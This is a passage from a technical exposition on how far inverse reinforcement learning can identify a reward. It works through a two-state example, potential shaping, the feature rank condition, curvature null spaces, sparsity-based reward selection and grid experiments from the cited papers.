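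In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse a common form of the method, which looks for the reward under which the expert's score, including the entropy bonus, falls least short of the best possible. They show that this shortfall equals the temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the one the reward predicts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, as they do for every reward in the plane, so all these rewards have a shortfall of zero.

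They also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method's excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. This result covers errors in both the weights and the predicted behaviour, but the error measure excludes differences in the weights that do not affect behaviour. More demonstrations therefore bring the estimate closer to the plane, but not to the true reward within it.

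Some versions of the method pick a point in the plane without announcing it. A common one assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of the environment's chance events. Cao and colleagues show that, when actions have random effects, fitting this formula generally amounts to choosing the reward under which every state has the same value. Such an agent has no reason to look ahead, so they call it "myopic". In the example, (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) is a reward of this kind. (Where actions always succeed, as they do there, the formula agrees with the entropy-regularised expert and does not force this choice.)

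Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate the reward from the shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learning agent's, and writes the classifier's score as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g should become the reward and h the potential. In Kang's analysis, if training succeeds completely and the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, the score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have found by counting the expert's actions. Splitting the score correctly into g and h takes further assumptions, including that the true reward depends only on the state.

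### States that the expert never reaches

So far the observer has known the policy in every state. If the expert never reaches a state, the observer sees no choices there, and the reward in that state is unconstrained. Suppose the example had a third state, C, which no action in A or B leads to, and the expert always started in A or B. The rewards of both actions in C could then be anything. The feasible set therefore has one free number for each state the expert reaches, and one per action for each state it doesn't reach.

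A randomising expert eventually tries everything, so it misses only the states it cannot reach. An exactly optimal expert also avoids some states it could reach. Rewards in those states are less free than in unreachable ones, because they must not give the expert a reason to go there. Suppose the discount factor is 1/2, and an optimal expert starts in B, where the reward is 1 per step, and always stays. The reward in A could be 10 per step, provided that moving from B to A carries a penalty above 8. Staying in A would be worth 20, or 10 when discounted by one step, so after the penalty the move would be worth less than the 2 the expert gets by staying in B.

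In a continuous environment, a driver who chooses among all possible steering angles has probability zero of choosing any particular one, so changing the reward at a single angle does not affect the distribution of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theory to continuous environments for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes on sets that the expert visits with probability zero. The potential may be different at each time step.

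Assuming a simple form for the reward does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. Inspired by Kalman's question of 1964, Cao and colleagues considered a controller that steers a single quantity under random noise and has a quadratic reward. The reward has six coefficients, but observing the policy gives only three numbers, so three remain free, including the additive constant.

### What other kinds of data hide

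In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes of reward would leave each of many kinds of data unchanged, assuming an unlimited amount of data. They let the reward depend on the next state as well, as r(s, a, s′), which introduces another undetectable change that they call S′-redistribution. If an action has several possible outcomes, the reward for one can be raised and the reward for another lowered, as long as the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

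| What the observer sees | Changes of reward that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| The Q-value of every action | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of an entropy-regularised expert | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories of that expert | The same, and any change to steps that the expert cannot reach |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
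| The exact total reward of each full trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every possible start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Only changes to impossible steps |

The second row also holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, which makes random errors but judges each action as if all its later actions would be optimal.

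In the last two rows, a person compares two pieces of behaviour and is more likely to choose the better one when the difference in reward is larger. Short comparisons can reveal potential shaping because the two pieces need not start or end in the same place. In the example, a person could compare one step of staying in B with one step from A to B. At a noise level of 1, they prefer staying in B with probability 0.731 if their reward is the true one, and with probability 0.269 if it is (1, 2, 0, 1).

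The noise helps because error-free comparisons would reveal which stretch is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues caution that learning the size of the difference depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula, and on the observer seeing each comparison often enough to measure its probability.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shaping and S′-redistribution preserve the ranking of all policies in the environment where the observer watched the expert. Any reward from the feasible set therefore works for planning in that environment, if the expert behaves as the model assumes. The guarantee is weaker for an exactly optimal expert, because rewards with the same optimal policy can still rank other policies differently,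 except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

The guarantee does not carry over to other environments, and even a slight change can break it if the reward may depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to its reward when it leads to A and subtracting 1,000 when it leads to B changes nothing the observer can see. If the probability of reaching A then rises to 51 per cent, the same alteration adds 20 to the action's average reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if two environments differ, however slightly, some rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly in the first are as wrong as a reward can be in the second.

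## Reward features and the rank condition for a unique answer

The two-state example has a plane of rewards because the observer let the reward be any four numbers. Many IRL methods allow only weighted sums of known features, r = Fw. If the features are well chosen, only one reward of this form lies in the plane, and the ambiguity disappears. Otherwise it remains, and the observer may not notice, because a solver returns an answer either way.

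Three problems can stop an observer from finding unique weights. The features may duplicate one another, some combination of them may amount to potential shaping, or the demonstrations may contain too little variety. All three produce a matrix whose rank is too low, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

### Features that duplicate one another

Suppose the observer of the two-state expert uses three features: "leaves B" (0, 0, 1, 0), "stays in B" (0, 0, 0, 1) and "in B" (0, 0, 1, 1). The last is the sum of the other two, so F has three columns but only rank 2. The weights (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all give the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 1).

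These three weight vectors express the same reward, so they lead to the same plans. A researcher whose solver returned (1, 1, 0) might mistake the weights for findings and report that the expert does not care about being in B.

Two features can also be duplicates only because of where the observer watched. If every gravel road in the area is steep and every other road is flat, "gravel" and "steep" have identical columns, and the observer can infer at most the sum of their weights from the behaviour. The sum is enough to predict routes in this area, but not in areas with flat gravel roads.

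### Features that imitate shaping

Now let the features be "in B" (0, 0, 1, 1) and "goes to B" (0, 1, 0, 1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so F has rank 2 and appears to pose no problem.

To see the problem, we need the shaping terms in matrix form. Let E have one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state, with a 1 where the pair belongs to that state and 0 elsewhere. Let P have the same shape and hold the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a). For any function v of the state, (E − γP)v then lists v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for every pair. This is a shaping term with potential −v, so the columns of E − γP generate all the shaping terms. In the example, the two matrices are:

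| State and action | F: "in B" | F: "goes to B" | E − γP: column A | E − γP: column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, to A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, to A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B, to B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

"In B" minus half of "goes to B" is (0, −0.5, 1, 0.5), which is the last column. The observer can therefore add any multiple of this combination to the reward without changing the behaviour. The log-odds of going to B are 0.5w₁ + w₂, and the observer can learn only this sum from the behaviour. The sum is 0.5 for the expert who likes B, with weights (1, 0), for the agent who enjoys the walk, with weights (0, 0.5), and for an agent who dislikes being in B but likes going there, with weights (−1, 1), so all three weightings predict the same choices.

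The two maximum entropy observers described earlier reached different rewards because one recorded places and the other recorded directions. Including both kinds of feature would not settle which reward is right. Going to B means being in B one step later, so rewarding one feature has the same effect on the expert's choices as rewarding the other by a fixed multiple. The same problem remains when actions are unreliable. If each action succeeds only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to the other state, the shaping term becomes "in B" minus 0.4 times "goes to B".

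### The rank condition

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for this problem. For an entropy-regularised expert whose true reward is some combination of the features, the behaviour determines the reward exactly if

rank[F, E − γP] = rank F + rank(E − γP),

where [F, E − γP] is the matrix formed by placing the two side by side.

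The proof compares two subspaces. Suppose that Fw and Fw′ both explain the behaviour. Their difference, F(w − w′), is a combination of the columns of F. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, it is also a shaping term, and so a combination of the columns of E − γP. It therefore lies where the two column spaces intersect. The dimension of this intersection is

rank F + rank(E − γP) − rank[F, E − γP],

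because adding the two ranks counts each shared direction twice, while the combined rank counts it once. Under the condition, this dimension is zero. The only vector in the intersection is then the zero vector, and the two rewards are equal.

The rank of E − γP always equals the number of states, n, because only v = 0 gives a zero shaping term. This follows from the same discounting argument that showed that each reward has just one value function. For the answer to be unique, the combined rank must therefore equal rank F + n. In the example with "in B" and "goes to B", the combined rank is 3 and would have to be 4.

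Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the condition as sufficient. It is also necessary if the weights can take any values. When the condition fails, some combination of features is a non-zero shaping term, and adding it to the true reward gives another reward that explains the same behaviour. A restriction on the weights, such as a bound, might exclude these alternative rewards.

There is also a limit on the number of useful features. With k actions per state, shaping takes up n of the reward's nk dimensions, so at most n(k − 1) independent features can pass. That allows two in the example, though not any two:

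| Features | Rank of F | Combined rank | Rank needed | What the behaviour determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in B" | 1 | 3 | 3 | The weight, 1 |
| "goes to B" | 1 | 3 | 3 | The weight, 0.5 |
| "in A", "in B" | 2 | 3 | 4 | The reward up to a constant |
| "in B", "goes to B" | 2 | 3 | 4 | Only 0.5w₁ + w₂ |
| "in B", "switches state" | 2 | 4 | 4 | Both weights |
| "leaves B", "stays in B", "in B" | 2 | 4 | 4 | The reward, but not the weights |

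"Switches state" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Together with "in B", it satisfies the rank condition because the two features affect the expert's choices differently. An expert who likes B tends to choose B from both states, whereas one who likes switching tends to choose B from A and A from B.

The combined rank for the pair "in A" and "in B" is one too low, as it is for "in B" and "goes to B", but the consequences are much milder. The combination the pair shares with the shaping terms is the constant reward, (1, 1, 1, 1). Constant rewards are always shaping terms, because E − γP turns a constant function into a constant reward. Any set of features that can add up to a constant therefore fails the strict test. When the combined rank is too low, an observer has to compute the shared combination to find out whether the ambiguity matters.

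### Unique but wrong

The feature "goes to B" passes the test on its own, with a unique weight of 0.5 and a perfect fit. But the expert's true reward gives nothing for going to B as such. The test assumes that the true reward is a combination of the features, which is false here. The observer can't detect this from the expert's behaviour, because the true and inferred rewards differ by a shaping term, which doesn't change behaviour.

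Features narrow the answer by ruling out some rewards in advance, not by extracting more information from the behaviour, so the answer is only as reliable as the reasons for ruling those rewards out.

Missing features can also damage imitation. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, where the learner can only tell whether the agent is in the middle cell. An expert who heads right and an agent who heads left then have the same feature totals, so a learner who matches those totals may copy the wrong one. The paper measures this risk by the length of the part of the true weight vector that lies in the null space of the map from the full features to those the learner sees. If the learner matches the expert's totals for the features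 it sees, the gap in their performance is at most this length times the distance between their full feature totals.

### When the expert also obeys a limit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's full condition covers experts who must respect safety constraints, such as a limit on how often they enter a certain area. Each constraint adds a column to E − γP, because a limit can keep part of an expert's preference from showing in their behaviour.

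Their simplest example has one state and two actions, and the second action's reward is 2 higher than the first's. At temperature 1, the expert would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent. An observer who knows the rule sees the expert choose it 75 per cent of the time. Any reward advantage of log 3 ≈ 1.10 or more would produce the same behaviour, so the observer learns only a lower bound on the advantage.

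The condition was tested on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. A version of the method with one feature for each of the 20 cells on the boundary met the condition. A version with a feature for every cell did not, because the 36 features add up to a constant, and the features of the cells in a restricted area add up to the column for that constraint.

Both versions learned from the expert's exact visit frequencies, and both reproduced its behaviour closely while the limits applied. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then lifted the limits. The boundary version's predicted behaviour still matched the expert's to within about 10⁻⁷, measured as the summed difference in visit frequencies. For the version with all 36 features, the difference was 0.021, which is small but about 160,000 times larger.

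### Grid tests with a deadline

*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea of intersecting subspaces to tasks with a fixed number of steps. The expert's behaviour is much more informative when the expert knows the deadline, because the policy changes as the end approaches and a single reward has to explain it at every step.

In the two-state example, a deadline separates the weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which no amount of data could separate without one. On the last step no future rewards remain, so the expert who likes B has no reason to go there and picks each action with probability 0.5. The agent who enjoys the walk still goes to B with probability 0.622. On every earlier step the two behave identically.

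More generally, choices on the last step reveal the differences between the immediate rewards of the actions in each state. A change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same must therefore add the same amount, u(s), to every action in state s. On the step before, the expert also takes the next state's reward into account, so the expected value of u at the next state must also be the same for every action.

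Shehab and colleagues tested three layouts of a 5 by 5 grid. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The task lasts 15 steps and starts from a single cell. The reward consists of 100 numbers, one for each action in each cell, and these tests used no features to restrict them.

On the open grid, the behaviour determines all 100 numbers up to a single constant, whichever cell the agent starts from. Without a deadline, 25 numbers would remain free. When Shehab and colleagues removed self-transitions, so that the agent could not stay in the same cell, the reward was no longer identifiable even up to a constant.

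Suppose an agent moves on a grid coloured like a chessboard. If every step takes it to a neighbouring cell, it alternates between black and white squares whichever moves it chooses. A bonus for standing on white then adds a total that depends only on the starting square, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. If the agent can also stay put by walking into the edge of the grid, it has some control over how long it spends on each colour, and its choices reveal whether it values the bonus.

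The other two layouts also fail. One has a strip of cells that the agent can leave but cannot enter, and the agent starts inside it. The other has a wall beside the left column, so an agent starting in the bottom left corner can only move up until it clears the wall. In each case the observer can change the rewards of the cells in the strip or along the wall without changing the policy. In the walled column, the agent passes through those cells whatever it chooses, so the observer cannot tell from its choices whether it likes them.

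Shehab and colleagues then added two landmarks to the walled grid, a burger joint and a vehicle charging station. They assumed that the reward depends only on the Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal and vertical steps) to each landmark, which reduces 100 unknown numbers to two weights. The reward became identifiable wherever they placed the landmarks. Of the four placements they illustrate, three determine the reward exactly and one determines it up to a constant.

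One would expect the weaker result if, for example, the landmarks stand in opposite corners. The two distances then add up to 8 in every cell, so each step towards the burger joint is also a step away from the charging station. An agent who likes burgers would behave identically to one who dislikes charging stations, much as an agent who likes B behaves like one who dislikes A.

The landmarks help because no combination of the two distances, apart from a constant, can reproduce a change in the rewards along the wall that leaves behaviour the same. If the agent enjoyed the left column for its own sake, its behaviour would look the same, and the method would still attribute all of it to burgers and charging. Shehab and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the exact policy at every step, and they leave finite data to future work.

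### Curvature and its null space

The rank condition determines only whether the answer is unique. In their 2026 work on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a curvature matrix H that also shows how strongly the behaviour reveals each combination of weights. Their method minimises the shortfall in the expert's score, and H contains the second derivatives of this shortfall with respect to the weights. If H sends a change of weights d to zero, the shortfall is flat in that direction, so minimising it cannot single out one point along d.

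When the expert picks an action, it can expect more of some features and less of others than if it had drawn an action from its usual probabilities. Let v be the vector of these differences, with one entry for each feature. The curvature given by H in direction d is the average of (d · v)², summed over the steps and divided by the temperature. It is zero only if the change d never favours one of the expert's actions over another.

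Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this null space consists of exactly the weight changes that leave the expert's distribution of trajectories the same.

Their theory covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the same calculation works for the two-state example. Compared with going to A, going to B adds 0.5 to the expected total of "in B" (one visit, discounted by one step) and 1 to that of "goes to B". This is true in both states, so every choice trades the two features in the same proportion. With the start equally likely in either state, the curvature matrix is

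H ≈ 0.235 × [0.5, 1; 1, 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by (1, −0.5) gives zero, and this is the same direction that the rank condition found.

The null space of H is the same at every value of the weights, and H does not depend on the demonstrations. Before recording any behaviour, an observer who knows the environment can therefore compute H with all the weights set to zero and find which combinations will remain hidden. The null space also contains directions that come from duplicate features, which do not change the reward. To identify these, the observer can multiply a direction d in the null space by F. If the result is zero, d comes from duplicate features. Otherwise, different rewards explain the same behaviour.

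### Demonstrations with too little variety

Even when the features pass the rank condition, as "in B" and "switches state" do, the recorded choices may give less information than the expert's full policy would. Suppose each recording starts in A and stops when the expert reaches B. The observer then sees only the choices made in A, where the expert goes to B 62.2 per cent of the time.

The weights (1, 0) explain this, and so do (0, 0.5), which describe an agent who likes moving and does not care where it is. The observer has no record of behaviour in B, where the expert would stay 62.2 per cent of the time and the agent who likes moving would leave 62.2 per cent of the time.

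The curvature matrix has the same gap if the observer estimates it by averaging over the recorded choices. At the true weights, going from A to B instead of staying changes the expected totals of the two features by (0.5, 0.88). In B, staying instead of going to A changes them by (0.5, −1.12). Records from A alone contain only the first vector, so the estimated matrix has rank 1, although the true one has rank 2. The policy-gradient matrix that some other methods estimate from demonstrations can lose rank in the same way.

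Recording choices in B solves this problem, but without a deadline, no recording from the same environment could separate "in B" from "goes to B". An observer who finds that a matrix estimated from data has low rank should therefore also compute the rank of [F, E − γP] from the environment. If that rank is high enough, more varied demonstrations can help.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method computes the curvature from a known environment, so the curvature's rank does not fall when demonstrations are scarce. Having fewer demonstrations instead makes the estimated weights less accurate. Their guarantee requires positive curvature in every direction, and the number of demonstrations required grows at least in proportion to the inverse of the smallest curvature. In an environment without chance events, if the features can express the true reward, standard large-sample theory gives an error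 variance inversely proportional to the curvature. Reaching the same accuracy in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

A reward can therefore be identifiable in theory and still be hard to learn. With a 15-step deadline, the expert who likes B and the agent who enjoys the walk differ only on the last step, so the other 14 choices in each demonstration don't help the observer tell them apart. To distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.622 on that step, at the conventional 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the observer would need roughly 130 demonstrations.

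## Choosing the sparsest reward

Features can make the reward unique, but only if the observer knows the right ones in advance. Otherwise, the observer can choose the simplest feasible reward. This usually means the sparsest, which has the fewest non-zero entries, feature weights, or changes from one time step to the next, depending on the method.

For an exactly optimal expert, the sparsest feasible reward is zero everywhere. Choosing the sparsest reward therefore gives a nonzero reward only when the expert randomises and favours some actions over others.

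### A six-way tie

In the two-state example, the feasible rewards are (0.5a, a − 0.5b, 1 − 0.5a + b, 1 + 0.5b). Setting any two of the four entries to zero fixes a and b, and there are six ways to choose the two entries. None of the six resulting rewards has a third zero, so they all tie for sparsest:

| Reward | Motive | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Likes being in B | 2 |
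| (−1, −1, 0, 0) | Dislikes being in A | 2 |
| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | Likes choosing "go to B" | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) | Dislikes choosing "go to A" | 1 |
| (0, 1, −1, 0) | Likes moving from A to B, dislikes moving back | 2 |
| (−1/3, 0, 0, 1/3) | Dislikes staying in A, likes staying in B | 2/3 |

Rewarding B and penalising A differ only by a constant, and so do rewarding the choice of B and penalising the choice of A. Adding a constant to every entry changes no decisions, but it changes which entries are zero. For example, the reward (1, 1, 2, 2) describes the same preferences as the true reward but has no zeros. Counting zeros therefore makes sense only if the researcher already knows which level of reward should count as zero, and the behaviour does not reveal this.

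### Replacing the count with a sum

Researchers call the number of non-zero entries the L0 norm. Minimising it is hard because it means searching through combinations of entries. A reward with 100 entries, such as one for a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten non-zero entries. *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

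The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Minimising it subject to linear constraints is a linear programme. The L1 norm tends to produce exact zeros because shrinking a small entry reduces the sum as fast as shrinking a large one. With a sum of squares, shrinking an entry that is already close to zero would barely reduce the penalty.

The theory of when L1 finds the sparse answer comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from a small number of measurements. Suppose the true reward is x, and S is the set of its non-zero entries. Every other feasible reward is x + v, where v is in the null space, which here means that v is a shaping term. Adding v can reduce the sum over S by at most Σ|vᵢ| over S. Outside S, where x is zero, it increases the sum by Σ|vᵢ|. So x has the smallest L1 norm if every non-zero shaping term satisfies

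Σ_{i in S} |vᵢ| < Σ_{i not in S} |vᵢ|.

The condition is also necessary for L1 to recover every reward whose non-zero entries lie in S. *Joint-sparse recovery from multiple measurements* (2009) credits this result to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. When the inequality holds for every set of up to k entries, the matrix has the null space property of order k. According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012), this property first appeared in Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore's *Compressed sensing and best k-term approximation*.

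In the example, S contains the two entries for state B. The absolute values of the shaping term (−1/3, 0, −1, −2/3) add up to 5/3 on S and 1/3 elsewhere, so the condition fails. Adding this term to the true reward gives (−1/3, 0, 0, 1/3), which has the smallest L1 norm in the plane.

So L1 selects one of the six tied rewards, but it is the wrong one. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, as in the earlier test, the L1 reward predicts that the expert will choose "go to B" with probability 0.54, but the true probability is 0.38.

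Larger environments do not necessarily fix this. In IRL, shaping a single state changes only the rewards for steps into or out of that state, so the null space contains many vectors concentrated on a few entries. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that when S is small, the null space is unlikely to contain such concentrated vectors. That is reasonable for the random measurement matrices the book goes on to analyse, but in IRL the environment determines the null space.

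For example, suppose an expert receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in a certain state, whichever of its k actions it takes. This reward has an L1 norm of k. Shaping can replace it with a reward for arriving in that state, equal to γ times the probability that the action leads there. The new norm is γ times the sum of these probabilities over all state-action pairs. Averaged over every choice of rewarded state, that sum is k, however many states there are, so for a typical state the reward for arriving has the smaller norm. In the two-state example, shaping turns the reward of the expert who likes B, with a norm of 2, into that of the agent who enjoys the walk, with a norm of 1.

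Minimising the L1 norm can fail to single out the true reward even when that reward has only one non-zero entry. An agent rewarded only for moving from A to B has the reward (0, 1, 0, 0), but the reward (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) explains the same behaviour and has the same L1 norm.

### Feature weights depend on units

Applying L1 to feature weights introduces another arbitrary choice. With the features "in B" and "goes to B", the weights must satisfy 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.5. Two solutions have a single non-zero weight: (1, 0), which describes the expert who likes B, and (0, 0.5), which describes the agent who enjoys the walk. Both have the same L0 norm, so minimising L0 does not separate them. Minimising L1 selects (0, 0.5), because its L1 norm is 0.5 and that of (1, 0) is 1.

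If we divide the second feature by 4, going to B counts as 0.25 instead of 1. The condition becomes 0.5w₁ + 0.25w₂ = 0.5, and the agent who enjoys the walk needs a weight of 2. L1 now picks (1, 0), the true reward, even though the expert and the environment haven't changed. Switching a distance feature from metres to kilometres would change the answer in the same way, because the weight would have to be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect.

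A common remedy is to scale the features to the same standard deviation. This makes the answer independent of units, but not necessarily correct. Over the four state-action pairs, "in B" and "goes to B" already have the same standard deviation, so L1 still selects "goes to B". The reward for going to B comes immediately, while the reward for being in B comes one step later and the expert discounts it by half. A feature with a delayed effect needs a larger weight to produce the same behaviour, and L1 penalises large weights.

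### Rewards that change as rarely as possible

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply sparsity to changes in the reward over time. They study tasks with a deadline in which the reward may change from step to step. For example, an agent might explore, get thirsty and look for water, then go home. Allowing the reward to change makes the ambiguity worse, because the observer can choose a different value function at every step. Shehab and colleagues select the feasible sequence of rewards with the fewest changes, which they call switches.

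The two-state example shows why this can help. With a deadline, as before, the expert who likes B has no preference between the actions on the last step. The constant reward (0, 0, 1, 1) explains this with no switches. An agent who enjoys the walk but loses interest on the last step would behave identically, but its reward switches once, so the rule picks the constant reward, which is the true one.

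Minimising the number of switches is an L0 problem, but this one has an exact solution that a computer can find quickly. The algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards:

1. For a given earlier step, check whether one constant reward explains the policy from that step to the end. This only requires solving linear equations.
2. Use bisection to find the earliest step for which the answer is yes. This works because a constant reward that explains a long stretch also explains any shorter stretch within it.
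3. Record a switch there, keep the values of the states at that point, and repeat for the steps before it.

Each stretch goes back as far as any constant reward allows, so no other division of the steps can need fewer switches. For this argument to work, the reward chosen for a later stretch must not make an earlier stretch harder to explain. It does not, because shaping the earlier reward with the same potential at every step can offset any difference in the values passed back, and the reward stays constant. (The printed proof changes the reward only on the last step of the stretch, which would make it vary over time, but shaping every step repairs the proof.)

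There can still be ties. Suppose the expert likes B for the first 10 of 20 steps and then stops caring. On step 10 it has no reason to choose B, because it would arrive when B no longer gives a reward. A reward of zero therefore explains every choice from step 10 onwards, and the algorithm places the switch one step too early. The only unchanging reward that then fits the first nine steps is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), up to an added constant. This explanation and the true one each have one switch, and the algorithm returns this one, in which the agent enjoys the walk.

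Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. When the observer has only recorded trajectories, the method accepts any reward that fits the estimated policy to within a statistical error bound. They scored the inferred switch times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 on average for random guesses. The averages over 10 random rewards were:

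| Trajectories | Switches found | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.881 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.674 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |

The method never found more switches than there were. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the explanation becomes simpler when the data are less certain. But when the method finds few switches, the reason may be a shortage of data rather than a stable expert.

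The error bound shows why the method needs so many trajectories. If visits are spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 trajectories provide 8,000 recorded choices for each cell at each step. For an action with probability 0.2, the bound allows an error of about 0.14 in the log-probability. Some of the switches changed each entry of the reward by at most 0.1, so the method could easily miss those switches. With 8 million trajectories, the allowed error falls to about 0.02.

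### As few features as possible

Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that change at every step but always combine the same few features. The observer does not know the features or how many there are. If the reward at each step is a column of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the smallest number of features that can produce all the columns. The rank is also the number of non-zero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Minimising the rank is hard for the same reason as minimising L0, so they minimise the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, just as L1 is minimised in place of L0.

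Shehab and colleagues tested this on an agent with two features, "at home" and "at the water", whose weights drifted randomly over time. Many pairs of features can produce the same rewards, so they used the true features to choose which pair to display. The displayed pair closely matched the true one, but an observer who did not know the true features could not have chosen it this way. The method by itself recovers only the set of rewards that the features can produce.

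The transfer test does not depend on that choice. They learned the reward from the exact policy on an open grid, then used it to plan on one grid with added walls and another with "sticky" cells, where every action fails to move the agent 80 per cent of the time. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Source of the predicted policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
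|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward with smallest nuclear norm | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Policy copied from the open grid | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The recovered reward closed 94 per cent of the gap between copying the old policy and using the true reward on the grid with walls, and 73 per cent on the grid with sticky cells. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than copying on both grids, even though it received the true features, but it was at a disadvantage because it fits a single constant reward and the true weights kept changing. Dynamic IRL, a method designed for animal behaviour, assumes that the weights follow a random walk, as they did here, but it still did worse than copying on the grid with walls.

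This is good evidence that preferring rewards with few features can help with transfer when the expert's reward also uses few features. The test does not show how well the method would work when the expert's reward uses many.

### Sparsity as a claim about the mind

Some applications give an independent reason to expect a sparse reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, studied 25 people walking through a virtual room. The participants were told to follow a path and, in some conditions, to collect targets, avoid obstacles or do both. The model has one module for each of these three goals and estimates a reward and a discount factor for each module.

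Zhang and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the rewards and interpret its strength as a limit on cognitive capacity. A driver may pass hundreds of objects but attend to only a few, so most objects should have a reward of zero at any moment. The penalty is also equivalent to a Laplacian prior, which makes rewards near zero more probable before the researcher sees any data.

In a simulated grid, the penalty reduced the amount of data needed when some modules were irrelevant. In the human experiment, the model's predicted directions were off by 28 degrees on average in the condition with all three goals, compared with 51 degrees for a standard Bayesian method. This accuracy is not evidence for sparsity, because the best penalty was close to zero, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to there being only three modules.

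A simpler model in the same study comes closer to testing sparsity. It gives irrelevant modules a reward of exactly zero and relevant ones 1 or −1. When people were told only to follow the path, it predicted their directions as accurately as the full model did. When they also had to collect targets, its average error was 30 degrees, against 27 for the full model. One likely reason is that people kept avoiding obstacles irrelevant to their task, though forcing the remaining rewards to be equal in size may also have added to the error.

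### Selecting features before fitting the reward

Robotics researchers often want sparse rewards because too many features can make learning fail. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with all the state variables, their squares and their products. They estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is, rank the features by how well each predicts this probability on its own, and keep the best. They then use maximum entropy IRL to find the weights of the remaining features.

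On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the selected features led to a score of 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for all the features and 93 for features chosen by hand. On two other tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a two-link arm, using all the features worked about as well as selecting some.

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) added products of three variables in a follow-up with simulated walking robots, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*. Their rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for the neural networks in adversarial IRL, and led to better policies on all four robots. The margin was small for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot (5,514 against 5,264), and large for the two-legged Walker2d (3,108 against 1,856).

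A short reward is also easier to edit. For HalfCheetah, doubling the weight of the forward-speed term raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09.

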